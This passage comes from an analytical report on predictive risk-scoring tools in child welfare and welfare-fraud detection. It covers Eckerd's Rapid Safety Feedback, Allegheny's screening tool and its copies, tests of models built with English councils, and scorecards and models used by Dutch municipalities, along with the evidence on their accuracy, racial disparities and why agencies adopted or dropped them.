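Nine other states were using the tool or working with Eckerd when Illinois stopped. By 2021 six of them had left or apparently left: Alaska, Connecticut, Louisiana, Ohio, Oklahoma and Tennessee. Alaska cited "difficulties in implementation and questionable results". Ohio decided, after long work on the algorithm, that it would do better to review a wider range of cases than the software picked out. Neither state is recorded as citing Illinois's decision. For the other four, Samant and colleagues found no reasons and at most a date, and they inferred the departures of Connecticut and Tennessee from changes to Eckerd's website.

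Officials in those states may well have read about Illinois's decision without recording it. The news spread widely enough that *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Associated Press, 2022) still cited it, more than four years later, as the notable example of a state dropping a predictive tool. Technical details spread less widely. Morisy requested the software and algorithm from Connecticut in 2016 (*Connecticut Department of Children and Families Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*), and the public-records site that hosts the request still lists it as awaiting a response.

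Procurement rules did the least to slow the tool. They didn't prevent the Illinois award, and the state inspector general criticized Sheldon's contracting only in July 2017, when the software had been in use for well over a year. The inspector general found that the department had processed no-bid contracts as grants (Kraft and Allen, 2017, *OEIG Slams DCFS and Former Director George Sheldon*). The no-bid contract that drew the most attention had gone to a different Florida company, whose consultant co-owned a house with Sheldon, according to WBEZ's *Report Says Ex-director Mismanaged Illinois Welfare Agency*.

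The change of director was probably the main reason Illinois dropped the tool. Walker had not chosen it and could drop it without admitting a mistake, and Sheldon's reputation by then made his contracts easy to give up. This was partly luck, though the department changed directors often, with ten in seven years according to ABC7 Chicago. The Tribune's influence is harder to judge because it published the 4,100 figure and Walker's decision together. Its reporting at least made the scores known outside the department, which no auditor or evaluator had done.

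Few new customers signed up after 2017. New Hampshire is not on any of Eckerd's earlier lists, so it probably joined later. Three Colorado counties began testing a different Eckerd model in 2018, which predicts which children will return to foster care. Most states already committed to Rapid Safety Feedback continued with it for a while. Indiana's version went live in January 2018, a month after Illinois dropped the tool, and was still running in 2021.

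## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool: a locally evaluated model copied elsewhere

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Like Rapid Safety Feedback, it scores families from records that agencies already hold. But Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, built the tool on its own records, paid outsiders to evaluate it and published their findings. The design came from research in New Zealand, whose government paid for the original model and then declined to use it.

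### New Zealand's refusal

Around 2012, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development asked researchers led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan whether linked benefit and child-protection records could identify young children at risk of maltreatment. The team published its model in 2013. Of the 10% of children with the highest scores, nearly half had a confirmed finding of maltreatment by age five.

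Officials then proposed to score about 60,000 newborn babies and not act on the scores for two years, so they could compare the predictions with what happened. Anne Tolley, the minister responsible, stopped the study in 2015, writing on the proposal that these were children, not lab rats. The government never put the model into use.

Tolley's objection was serious because officials would have known which babies had the highest scores and done nothing extra for them. But the decision also ended a validation study. Researchers can avoid this dilemma by scoring closed cases, as Vaithianathan's team did in Pennsylvania.

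### From a phone call to a score

The county invited proposals in 2014 and chose Vaithianathan's team, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The researchers built the model from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, with about 800 pieces of information available for each. Hotline workers, known as screeners, began using it in August 2016.

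Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of abuse. Counties can choose whether to investigate the rest, which mostly concern neglect and made up 79% of Allegheny's reports in 2017. When one of these comes in, the screener records the allegation and everyone in the household. The software looks these people up in a database that links child-protection files with court, jail and birth records and other county data. For each child, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years, and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. The model does not use race as an input.

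The screener sees only the highest score in the household. If it is 18 or more and there is a child under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number. Investigation then becomes the default, and only a supervisor can approve dismissing the report. If the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, dismissal becomes the default. In all other cases the screener sees the number and decides without a default. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

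The county wanted the tool because screeners had too little time to read all the records available to them. In a 2024 review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that screeners used to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismiss one in four of the highest-risk ones. The risk levels appear to come from the model, so the comparison shows that screeners and the model disagreed, but not which was right.

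### What changed in Allegheny

Allegheny County began looking for evaluators in 2015, a year before the tool's launch. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compares about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. It uses interrupted time series analysis, which involves projecting the earlier trend forward and checking whether outcomes jumped or changed direction once the tool was in use.

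The findings were mixed. A larger share of investigations led to further action, or to another report within 60 days, which suggests that screeners got better at choosing which reports to investigate. Part of this gain faded over time, and it faded faster for Black children. Decisions to dismiss a report may have become slightly less accurate. The share of reports that screeners investigated stopped falling. The 11 busiest screeners did not become more consistent with one another, though a real change could be hard to detect in such a small group.

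At the same time, the county changed its rule requiring a home visit before dismissing a report about a child under seven, lowering the age to four. The evaluation therefore measured the combined effect of the score and the rule change.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used a longer run of data, covering 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to September 2019. Two of the three researchers had helped build the tool, and they disclosed this and their interests in a data consultancy. Before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3 points.

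This comparison assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues relaxed that assumption by using abuse reports as a control group, because the county investigates all of them whatever the score. Relative to that group, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half. The margin of error is about 1.8 points either way, so the evidence for a fall is only suggestive.

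Most of the change came from the highest-scoring reports, for which investigation is the default. Among these, the gap in investigations between Black and white families fell by 6 points out of 9.2, apparently in part because screeners chose to investigate high-risk white families they would previously have dismissed. The smaller gap therefore didn't necessarily mean fewer investigations of Black families. Across all reports, the gap dropped sharply in the first year and then partly reopened, but the reduction lasted among the highest-scoring reports.

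Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted missed cases, which they defined as reports that screeners dismissed but that were followed by a court removing a child within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. The score is itself a prediction of removal, so this test has the weakness of any test that relies on a proxy.

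Some of these figures were larger in earlier versions. The county's 2024 review, citing a 2023 draft, reported that the tool had cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk families by 83%, but the figure in the published paper is 65%. Officials elsewhere who had read only the county's review would have overestimated the tool's effect, though both versions found that the gap had narrowed.

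### Why the studies seem to disagree

Critics of the tool usually cite a 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. It compared the families the county would have investigated by following the scores alone with those chosen by screeners who could see the scores. The scores alone would have produced a 20-point gap in investigation rates between Black and white children, while the screeners' decisions produced a 9-point gap. These results are reasonably consistent with the figures from Rittenhouse and colleagues.

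| Who decides | Black-white gap in the share of reports investigated |
|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 10.9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 7.6 points in one study, 9 in the other |
| The score alone | 20 points |

Comparing the bottom two rows suggests that screeners had to correct a biased score, while comparing the top two suggests that the score made screeners fairer. Both can be true, though the rows are only roughly comparable because the two teams used different samples. A score with a large racial gap can still narrow the gap in screeners' decisions if it helps them notice high-risk families of any race whom they would have missed.

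Rittenhouse and colleagues call the score-alone comparison purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That fairly describes the county's policy, but the comparison still matters to other agencies, since a buyer with fewer staff or a stricter default could end up closer to the bottom row.

Allegheny's own screeners have not followed the scores blindly. During the tool's first year, a technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores, and a 2020 study found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Another early study found that when a score made investigation the default, supervisors overrode that default in about a quarter of cases.

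The top two rows are also disputed. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) agreed that decisions made with the tool were far less unequal than the scores alone, but found no change in disparities compared with the period before the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a smaller gap after the launch whether or not they adjusted for the kind of allegation, so that adjustment does not explain the disagreement. Two of the tool's builders co-wrote the Rittenhouse evaluation, so it is not enough to settle the matter.

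In 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argued that several technical choices in the tool were really policy choices. One was to use records from the jail and from publicly funded health services. Families who can pay for private treatment leave no such health records. Virginia Eubanks had made much the same objection in *Automating Inequality* (2018). The ACLU also objected to the tool's use of details that parents can never change, such as an old jail record.

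It also criticised the choice to show the highest score in the household. If 15% of children score 18 or more, a family with one child has a 15% chance of reaching the high-risk threshold. A family with three children would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) if siblings' scores were independent. Siblings' scores are closely related, so the real increase is smaller, but larger families are still more likely to reach the threshold. In Allegheny, reports involving Black children tend to involve more children. Testing the tool's accuracy doesn't establish whether using the highest score is a fair way to choose whom to investigate.

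### Copies in Colorado, California and Pennsylvania

Allegheny County has advised other agencies on similar tools. Its 2024 review listed Los Angeles County and the Colorado counties of Douglas, Larimer and Arapahoe among the agencies using them. Northampton County, also in Pennsylvania, tried a similar score, and Oregon used one statewide until 2022.

| Place | Records used to build the model | Testing |
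|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | Denver area, leaving out Douglas | Randomised trial, disrupted by the pandemic |
| Larimer County | Statewide, including Larimer | Randomised trial |
| Arapahoe County | Little public information | Little public information |
| Los Angeles County | Probably Californian records | Accuracy tests on Californian cases |
| Northampton County | Unclear | Randomised trial |
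| Oregon | The state's own | The state's own checks |

Most of these agencies copied Allegheny's method, using a new model that their developers fitted to records from the same state or region. Colorado's model lacks some of the data that Allegheny's uses, but its developers had about 500,000 records to train it on. It separates high-risk from low-risk children slightly better, scoring 0.76 against 0.72 for Allegheny's, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

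For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues transcribed video of 41 Douglas County meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports, some with the score and some without. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When staff disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to a family's past. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

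### The Larimer trial

The strongest evidence comes from Larimer, where Grimon and Mills found 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury in the group with the tool. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Families who were reported again stayed in their original group, which prevented the control group from gradually gaining access to the scores.

The paper's early drafts reported that, with the score available, teams seemed less likely to investigate high-scoring families and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills have since withdrawn that finding because the pattern disappeared once they excluded 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool.

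The corrected result is still rather odd, because teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, with or without the tool, even though the score predicted later harm. This is partly justified because Colorado's model doesn't include the new allegation, which largely determines whether the law requires an investigation, and because the agency had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year.

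Grimon and Mills looked in the teams' notes for how the score could have protected children even if teams did not follow it. With the score available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a concern was new, and nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases. They think the score summarised a family's history and left teams more time to think about the current report. Investigators also found injuries more often among the children that teams with the score chose to investigate, which suggests those teams were choosing better. But the trial could not rule out that any reminder to consider a family's history would have worked as well.

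The size of the benefit is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the change in injury admissions runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. The combined index of six kinds of harm fell slightly, and the fall was barely statistically significant. The January 2025 version of the paper by Grimon and Mills had put the fall in injuries at 29%. An earlier claim that the tool had significantly reduced racial and other disparities in harm resulted from a software error, and the corrected estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The corrections are to the researchers' credit, but they are also a reason not to buy a tool based on an early draft of a study.

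The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that, so even a modest reduction in harm could justify it. Larimer made the score available for every family when the trial ended in March 2022, without waiting to find out whether it reduced harm. The researchers did not yet have the last of their hospital records.

### Results from other counties

In a second randomised trial, in Northampton, supervisors received the score at a later stage to help them decide which cases needed closer attention. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports the trial, which covered 4,752 reported children over 14 months. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and new maltreatment reports fell. The researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

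Unlike the teams in Larimer, supervisors in Northampton evidently acted on high scores. That makes the result harder to interpret, because people are less likely to report a child who no longer lives with the family under suspicion. Fewer reports may therefore partly reflect more removals, and they don't show whether those removals were good for the children.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) found much less in a large western county, where they analysed about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 for *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. The county's software could show the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which accidentally created a comparison group. Morning teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a gentler form of assessment, but the score made no difference to high-risk reports and its effects faded. Vaithianathan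 has an interest in the success of such tools, which makes this disappointing result more credible.

Allegheny's gains in accuracy also faded, as did much of its reduction in the overall racial gap. An agency that judges a score by its first few months is therefore likely to overestimate the score's effect over several years.

### California and Oregon

Before California decided whether to adopt a predictive model, researchers built a trial version from the state's child-protection records and compared it with Structured Decision Making, a points-based checklist that staff fill in by hand. Among the 7% of children each method rated at highest risk, about 75% of the model's group later entered foster care, compared with 50% of the checklist's group. The state nevertheless abandoned its plans, partly because of concerns about racial equity, while Los Angeles County went ahead with a similar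 model.

Oregon began using a score called the Safety at Screening Tool in 2018. Allegheny's example inspired it, but the state's own analysts built it and tried to correct the scores for racial bias. Allegheny did not publish its impact evaluation until 2019, so Oregon cannot have relied on those findings when it adopted the tool.

In April 2022 the Associated Press published an investigation of Allegheny's tool that drew heavily on the Carnegie Mellon study. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon who had already raised concerns about such tools, then asked the state's human services department about racial bias. In May the department told staff that the hotline would stop using the score at the end of June, partly to reduce disparities. Wyden welcomed the decision and said such choices were too important to leave to untested algorithms.

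The press and the senator probably influenced the timing, but they may not have been the only cause. Oregon was moving its hotline to Structured Decision Making, and a department spokesman said the old score would not work with the new process. A state seldom chooses and introduces a new screening system in a few weeks, so the change may already have been under way.

The news reports concerned Allegheny's model, and mostly what would have happened if its scores had been applied without human judgment. They did not show that Oregon's decisions had become less fair. Oregon's replacement, Structured Decision Making, was not clearly better tested. About two-thirds of American states use some version of this checklist, but agencies seldom check its weights against their own cases. Oregon's old model was built on the state's own records, and the checklist had done worse in the Californian comparison,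 at least at predicting foster care. Dropping the model answered the public criticism but did not settle which method served families better.

### Who has acted on the evidence

Few agencies have copied Allegheny. At a federal meeting in late 2025 to encourage wider adoption, officials presented research and successful examples to 21 state and local agencies from many states. According to StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, only California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania had counties that used such models. Oregon's inclusion conflicts with the state's withdrawal of its tool in 2022, unless counties there use something else.

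Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the slow spread to concern about racial bias. Erin Dalton, Allegheny's director of human services, told StateScoop that states feared their data were too poor. The need to link local records and fit a model to them probably discouraged some agencies too. A supplier selling a finished product would not have faced that obstacle. Price does not explain the slow spread, since Larimer's tool cost far less to run than the $90,000 a year that Eckerd charged for Rapid Safety Feedback.

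Advocates now cite Allegheny as proof that such tools work. In June 2026 FREOPP, an American think tank, described a growing national movement and linked Allegheny's tool to a 23% reduction in child deaths and near-deaths. None of the Allegheny studies described here measured deaths, and the association is open to the same doubts as the before-and-after figures from Hillsborough County. The trials in Larimer and Northampton are better evidence, though their results are less dramatic.

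No agency is clearly on record as adopting a score because of either trial. Idaho planned to start a pilot of its own predictive model in January 2026 and extend it statewide in March. Two months is long enough to find faults in the software, but too short to check predictions like those of Allegheny's model, which cover up to two years. It is also too short to learn whether the score's effects on staff would last, and in other counties the early effects have faded.

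## Predictive models in English children's services: tests by a national research centre

A national research centre in England built predictive models with four councils at once, set a pass mark before starting its analysis, and reported in 2020 that none of the models met it. American counties that used a family-scoring model usually had researchers study it one county at a time.

Several councils were already trying such models by then. English councils must protect children from serious harm. They also offer "early help", which is voluntary support for families whose problems are not yet that serious. The models scored families or children so that staff could offer help sooner.

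### Why councils wanted lists of families

From 2012, central government's Troubled Families programme paid councils partly according to how many families they enrolled and could show had made progress. The programme later became Supporting Families, and its ninth annual report, the UK government's *Supporting Families Whole Family Working Informing Future System Reform*, still counts "successful family outcomes". To claim the money, a council first had to find families with several problems at once, using evidence held in separate school, police and housing records. Software that joined up those records helped with this even if its predictions were poor.

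The Guardian's *Councils use 377,000 people’s data in efforts to predict child abuse* (2018) identified at least five councils that had developed or introduced a predictive system. Hackney and Thurrock had hired Xantura, which also sold the software that scored housing benefit claims. Newham and Bristol had built their own systems, and Brent was working on one to predict which young people might be exploited by gangs.

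Other counts are higher. In *We need to talk about machine learning*, Michael Sanders, who ran the research centre, wrote that about ten councils were using machine learning in children's social care. The University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care* cites a study that found 53. The definitions differ, and councils don't always describe their software in the same way. *FoI Responses working paper* (2021) reports that many councils that denied using data analytics had systems capable of prediction. Some called what they did "data matching".

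### Hackney's pilot

Hackney, in east London, began trying Xantura's Early Help Profiling System in 2015. The system combined records on school attendance, youth offending, domestic abuse and earlier referrals to social workers, and scored each family's risk. After two years of testing, it began producing a monthly list of 10 to 20 families.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that London Councils, which represents the capital's boroughs, had arranged the trial and invited every borough to join. Its innovation programme, run with the professional services firm EY, paid £91,400 of Hackney's costs. London Councils also advertised the system to boroughs in *Venture Spotlight*, with the line "Intrigued yet? Read on". A borough might reasonably have given this more weight than a supplier's brochure, since the boroughs themselves had set up London Councils.

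Apolitical, a website for public servants, reported that the model was "around 80% accurate". That figure means little without a base rate. If 5% of families needed help and the model's sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, only about 17% of the families it flagged would need help.

Reports of the system's results also conflicted. In 2018 the trade press credited its alerts with early help for 400 families. That October the council told a local newspaper that alerts had prompted no action, because the system was still on trial alongside normal work (Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families*). Local Liberal Democrats later learned through information requests that the system had found seven children, previously unknown to the council, who would benefit from early help. Hackney had paid Xantura £361,400 since 2015, some of it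 possibly for other work, so the cost was at most about £52,000 for each of those children.

The council did not tell families that it was using their records, arguing that this could prejudice the work. At first, it also refused to say which datasets the system used, because Xantura considered the information commercially sensitive.

Hackney ended the pilot in October 2019. Critics had focused on privacy, but the council said that the data had been more limited than expected and of variable quality, and that the system had not produced useful enough insights to justify more spending (Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019)). Running the alerts alongside normal work was a sensible local test, but Hackney published no accuracy figures from it, so another council considering the same product could learn little except that Hackney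 had found it disappointing.

### The test in four councils

What Works for Children's Social Care was a research centre that the Department for Education funded to find out which social work practices help children. It published its study of machine learning in September 2020, after 18 months' work with four councils, one each in the North West, South West, West Midlands and South East. The councils supplied three to seven years of records, and practitioners in each council chose two outcomes to predict. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) lists all eight. When a social worker is deciding whether or how far to intervene, the models predict whether the case will later become more serious.

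| Starting point | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|
| Staff take no further action | Family returns within 12 months, then child protection plan or care |
| Staff take no further action | Case open again within 12 months, at a less serious level |
| First contact about a child (two predictions) | Child protection plan or care within 12 months |
| Referral | Child protection plan, care or similar, between three months and two years later |
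| Successful end of early help | Referral to statutory services within 12 months |
| Authorisation of an assessment | Child protection plan, 1 to 12 months later |
| Authorisation of an assessment | Care, 1 to 12 months later |

*A child protection plan sets out how a council will keep safe a child it judges to be at risk of significant harm.*

The researchers built four versions of the model for each of eight outcomes. The versions differed in whether they used text from social workers' reports, with names disguised, and in whether they learned only from earlier cases, as a model in real use must. This makes 32 models, although Clayton and colleagues give results for 24. No model passed, whichever total is used.

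The pass mark was an average precision of 0.65. To calculate average precision, a tester ranks all cases by score, works out the precision at each real case (the share of cases ranked that high or higher that are real), and averages the results. If the only real cases were in first, third and sixth place, the precisions would be 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the average precision 0.72. A random ranking scores roughly the base rate, which was only 2% to 7% for seven of the eight outcomes, so guessing would have scored about 0.02 to 0.07 on those. The centre still considered 0.65 a low threshold and would recommend a higher one for a model in use.

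On average the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. For 1,000 cases with a base rate of 5%, those rates would give the following results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Case became more serious | 10 | 40 |
| Case did not | 15 | 935 |

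This model classifies 94.5% of cases correctly. According to Community Care, Somerset's council once reported a "success rate of 95%" for an algorithm it had developed with the Behavioural Insights Team, formerly the government's "nudge unit". A model with that success rate could be good or as weak as this one.

The example also shows that the models probably did much better than chance. Picking 25 cases at random would find one or two children at risk, while the model finds ten. Clayton and colleagues advised anyone using such a tool to consider whether its predictions were "really any better than guessing", which is harsher than their own averages suggest. If a flag only prompts an offer of voluntary help, a council might accept six wrong flags in ten. The missed cases are harder to accept, because a social worker who is already worried about one of the 40 children the model missed might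 be reassured by the absence of a flag.

Ten of the 24 models scored above 0.65 on the area under the curve, and Allegheny's model scores 0.72 on the same measure. Clayton and colleagues gave those results little weight, because a model can score well largely by correctly classifying the many children who are not at risk. Allegheny's model probably separates cases better than most of the English models, but it might still have failed the centre's stricter test.

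Adding text from social workers' reports improved some models and made others worse. This surprised Sanders, who had found in earlier research with the Behavioural Insights Team that text helped considerably in one borough. Sanders suggested that staff turnover and changes in practice alter what social workers write, so a model trained on old reports may be less accurate on new ones.

The centre also polled 129 social workers. Only 26% supported the most popular use, helping to identify families for early help, and 34% thought social workers should not use predictive tools at all.

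### What the study could and could not settle

One centre did work that each of the four councils would otherwise have had to pay for, and any other council could read the results. The researchers set the pass mark in advance, so they could not choose a more lenient one after seeing the scores. They also had no product to sell, whereas a supplier with the same results would have had good reason not to publish them. Hackney had no product to sell either, but it published only a short explanation.

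The main weakness of the tests is that the centre tested models it had built itself. Xantura's customers could reply that the company's product was different, and the Hackney and Bristol systems drew on police, school and housing records as well as social work files. Sanders responded that anyone who said such models worked should now "transparently publish how effective their models are".

Small samples also limited the models. A council with 2,000 referrals, of which 3% become serious, has only 60 serious cases for a model to learn from. Clayton and colleagues thought that more cases might improve just over half the models, but that adding older ones was unlikely to help. A single council would therefore have to wait for new cases or pool records with its neighbours.

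The researchers measured the models' accuracy, not what happens to children when staff see a score. In Larimer County's trial, injuries fell even though teams did not simply follow the score, so a fairly weak model might still help. But no English council had run such a trial, and the 2020 result gave little reason to assume one would succeed.

Sanders suggested that central government, or the national associations of councils and of children's services directors, should police the use of machine learning until someone showed that it worked. The centre itself could only publish its findings. The Department for Education replied that it expected more councils to use machine learning. The directors' association thought the technology might be worth exploring further.

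### Bristol's exploitation models

Hackney had dropped its system almost a year before the study came out, but Bristol kept using its models for nearly three years after that. Bristol's city council and Avon and Somerset Police had formed a joint team in 2015, which combined about 35 datasets in the Think Family Database. The team then built a model that scored children's risk of sexual exploitation, using records from the charity Barnardo's on about 1,000 abused children. A second model, for criminal exploitation, followed in 2019.

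Gary Davies, who led the team, told Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, that most of the highest-scoring children already had social workers. The models then got worse in Bristol, where they began, because the police tried to extend them to all five council areas that the force covers. When talks on sharing data with the other councils stalled, the force stopped using Bristol's council data and relied on police records alone. Staff noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable no longer appeared in the results. Some recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars.

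Bristol shut down both models in May 2023, after staff had judged them "not fit for operational use", The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn't safeguarding* (2026) reported. At about the same time, the non-profit Social Finance completed a review for Bristol and Somerset, which was planning a similar system. The reviewers found that the database helped staff respond sooner but that the risk scores were its "weakest element". Somerset had helped to commission the review, and few buyers seek an outside assessment of an early adopter's tool before copying it. But Somerset got no accuracy figures, because nobody could find the models' source code or the list of variables they used. The council and the police apparently kept no record of why they abandoned the models.

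Bristol still uses another model to predict which young people will be out of education, work and training after they leave school. Davies has set up a company that supports councils and their partners with data analytics.

### Little sign of an effect on adoption

No council appears to have cited the 2020 study as its reason for dropping or refusing a predictive tool. In Bristol, the surviving evidence suggests that the reason was staff experience. The study may have discouraged councils that were only considering a purchase, but there is no reliable count of councils using these tools before and after 2020 to show whether adoption slowed.

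Some promotion continued. Redden and colleagues report that London Councils recommended Xantura's predictive technology to councils during the pandemic. Barking and Dagenham, another London borough, worked with EY and Xantura on a system called OneView, which EY presents as a way to spot likely problems six to nine months before a crisis. But according to the borough's own account in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?*, it had mainly used OneView to share data between departments and hoped to use it for prediction later.

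In 2024, three and a half years after the study, the Department for Education published *Guidance for developing data analytics tools*. It has chapters on testing, bias and procurement, and in the main guidance the department tells councils to consider whether they need such a tool at all. The guidance is not binding, so a council can still buy a model without testing it. Ofsted, which inspects children's services, doesn't approve software before councils buy it, so its inspectors could at most criticise a tool already in use.

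The research centre has since merged into a new body, Foundations. According to *AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026), councils now use AI mostly for note-taking, transcription and translation, though some still use predictive analytics, and there is little robust evidence of impact for any of these uses.

The Ministry of Justice announced in February 2026 that it would use machine learning to identify children at risk. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026) found the plans strikingly similar to what Bristol had tried. After reading the newspaper's findings, the Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, called for national standards and independent oversight of algorithms in children's services. In January 2020, an ethics review commissioned by the research centre had already called for mandatory national standards, according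 to the University of Oxford's *New report on ethics of machine learning techniques in children’s social care*.

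## Welfare fraud scoring in Dutch municipalities

About 350 Dutch municipalities pay the same minimum-income benefit, social assistance, under a national law, the Participation Act. Municipalities are responsible for carrying out that law, as their association, VNG (2023), told the minister for social affairs. Each decides whom to check for fraud and what software to use, whereas British councils scored housing benefit claims under conditions that a government department had set.

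The Netherlands is a good place to compare tools. Well over a hundred municipalities shared one spreadsheet, Nissewaard hired a data company, and Rotterdam and Amsterdam had their own models. A national scandal and a national court judgment then reached all of them at about the same time, so it is possible to see which municipalities carried on despite both.

### The shared scorecard

The fraudescorekaart, which the national employment agency had made available across the country, was by far the most widely used tool. *Fraudescorekaart meldpunt*, a report by FNV, the country's largest trade union federation, counts 158 municipalities that used it at some point from 2004 onwards. The number using it in any one year was probably lower.

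Staff filled in the scorecard when someone applied for social assistance. It produced separate scores for several kinds of fraud, including undeclared work, hidden savings and secretly living with a partner. Applicants received points for their occupation, neighbourhood, education and debts. Taxi drivers, hairdressers, builders, owners of small cleaning firms and people living on caravan sites scored high. Lighthouse Reports found that many of the indicators, such as "risk neighbourhood", were based on opinion rather than statistics. Some of the traits might predict fraud, since income is easier to hide when customers pay cash, but nobody could tell which ones did without outside validation.

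In July 2022 FNV asked claimants to calculate their scores using a reconstruction the journalists had published, and 165 people responded. Ninety of them thought a high score had brought them extra checks, and 24 of those described home visits. One recalled an officer who searched the house at eight in the morning and counted the toothbrushes. People who had been through such visits were the most likely to respond, and respondents calculated their scores years afterwards, so the survey doesn't show how many checks the scorecard caused.

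The scorecard's national use ended in 2020, but accounts differ on why. According to FNV, VNG warned municipalities to stop after a court ruled against SyRI, a national fraud detection system. Internal emails obtained by Lighthouse Reports show that officials worried about how the scorecard would look after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Neither account mentions a test of the scorecard.

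Five municipalities near Utrecht kept using the DPS-Matrix, a separate program that contained the same calculations. Four of them, which ran their benefits jointly, planned in February 2022 to continue using it. Low-risk applicants got a quicker decision and high-risk applicants a full investigation. In a passage copied by the local blogger Stylo (2022), their plan stated that the method had proved its worth and reported that 81% of applicants between 2017 and 2021 had been rated low risk and 19% high risk. Sorting applicants at random could produce the same split, so these figures are not evidence that the method worked.

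When journalists asked them for comment that June, the four municipalities said they would stop. Veenendaal, the fifth municipality, made its decision in early July, according to Stylo's list of press coverage.

### Nissewaard and Totta Data Lab

Staff in Nissewaard, a municipality near Rotterdam, compared claimants' files with tips from the public and alerts from national registers before the municipality used a model. This took three hours per file, according to Gemeente Nissewaard's *Functionaris gegevensbescherming over gebruik algoritmen*, an account by the municipality's data protection officer. Nissewaard hired the company Totta Data Lab to estimate the risk that each claimant was committing fraud or receiving money unlawfully.

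Totta trained its model on past fraud cases and also had it flag claims that looked unusual. *Algorithm predicts welfare fraud*, an article in the Dutch engineering magazine De Ingenieur, reported that various municipalities used the model and that two to five of the ten highest-ranked cases led to sanctions. The model did better than random selection only if fewer of ten randomly chosen cases would have led to sanctions.

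Rotterdam investigated some of its welfare claimants at random and found that about 21% had broken a rule, deliberately or not. At that rate, ten random names would include two or more rule-breakers about two times in three, so the bottom of Totta's range is no better than chance. Five or more would turn up only about one time in 25, so the top of the range is much better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Totta because not every broken rule leads to a sanction. Rotterdam's rate may also not hold elsewhere, so Nissewaard needed a similar figure for its own claimants to judge Totta's result.

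The research institute TNO later evaluated the model, and the government summarised its findings in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament. TNO found it hard to check whether Totta met the legal and procedural requirements for using the algorithm, including those on transparency. It also found that the program gave different results for the same input, so a claimant might have been investigated after one run and not after another.

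Neither finding shows whether the model beat chance. A ranking can vary from run to run and still be better than random selection, as long as the same people usually come near the top. But an evaluator cannot give one accuracy figure for a program whose output changes, and an official cannot explain to a claimant why the software flagged them. Nissewaard stopped using the model in July 2021 because of TNO's conclusions.

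### Rotterdam

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 social assistance recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people, along with others chosen at random or for themed checks.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' remarks, some of them about physical appearance. The software combined 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions about the claimant. Every new tree corrected some of the errors left by the earlier ones, and the software converted the trees' total into a score between 0 and 1.

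In April 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *Gekleurde technologie*, which reported that nobody evaluated whether the city's algorithms worked better than older methods. The city also had no complete list of the algorithms it used, and nobody had overall responsibility for them. The report warned that low literacy could act as a proxy for other characteristics in the fraud model and bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The city's executive accepted all six recommendations.

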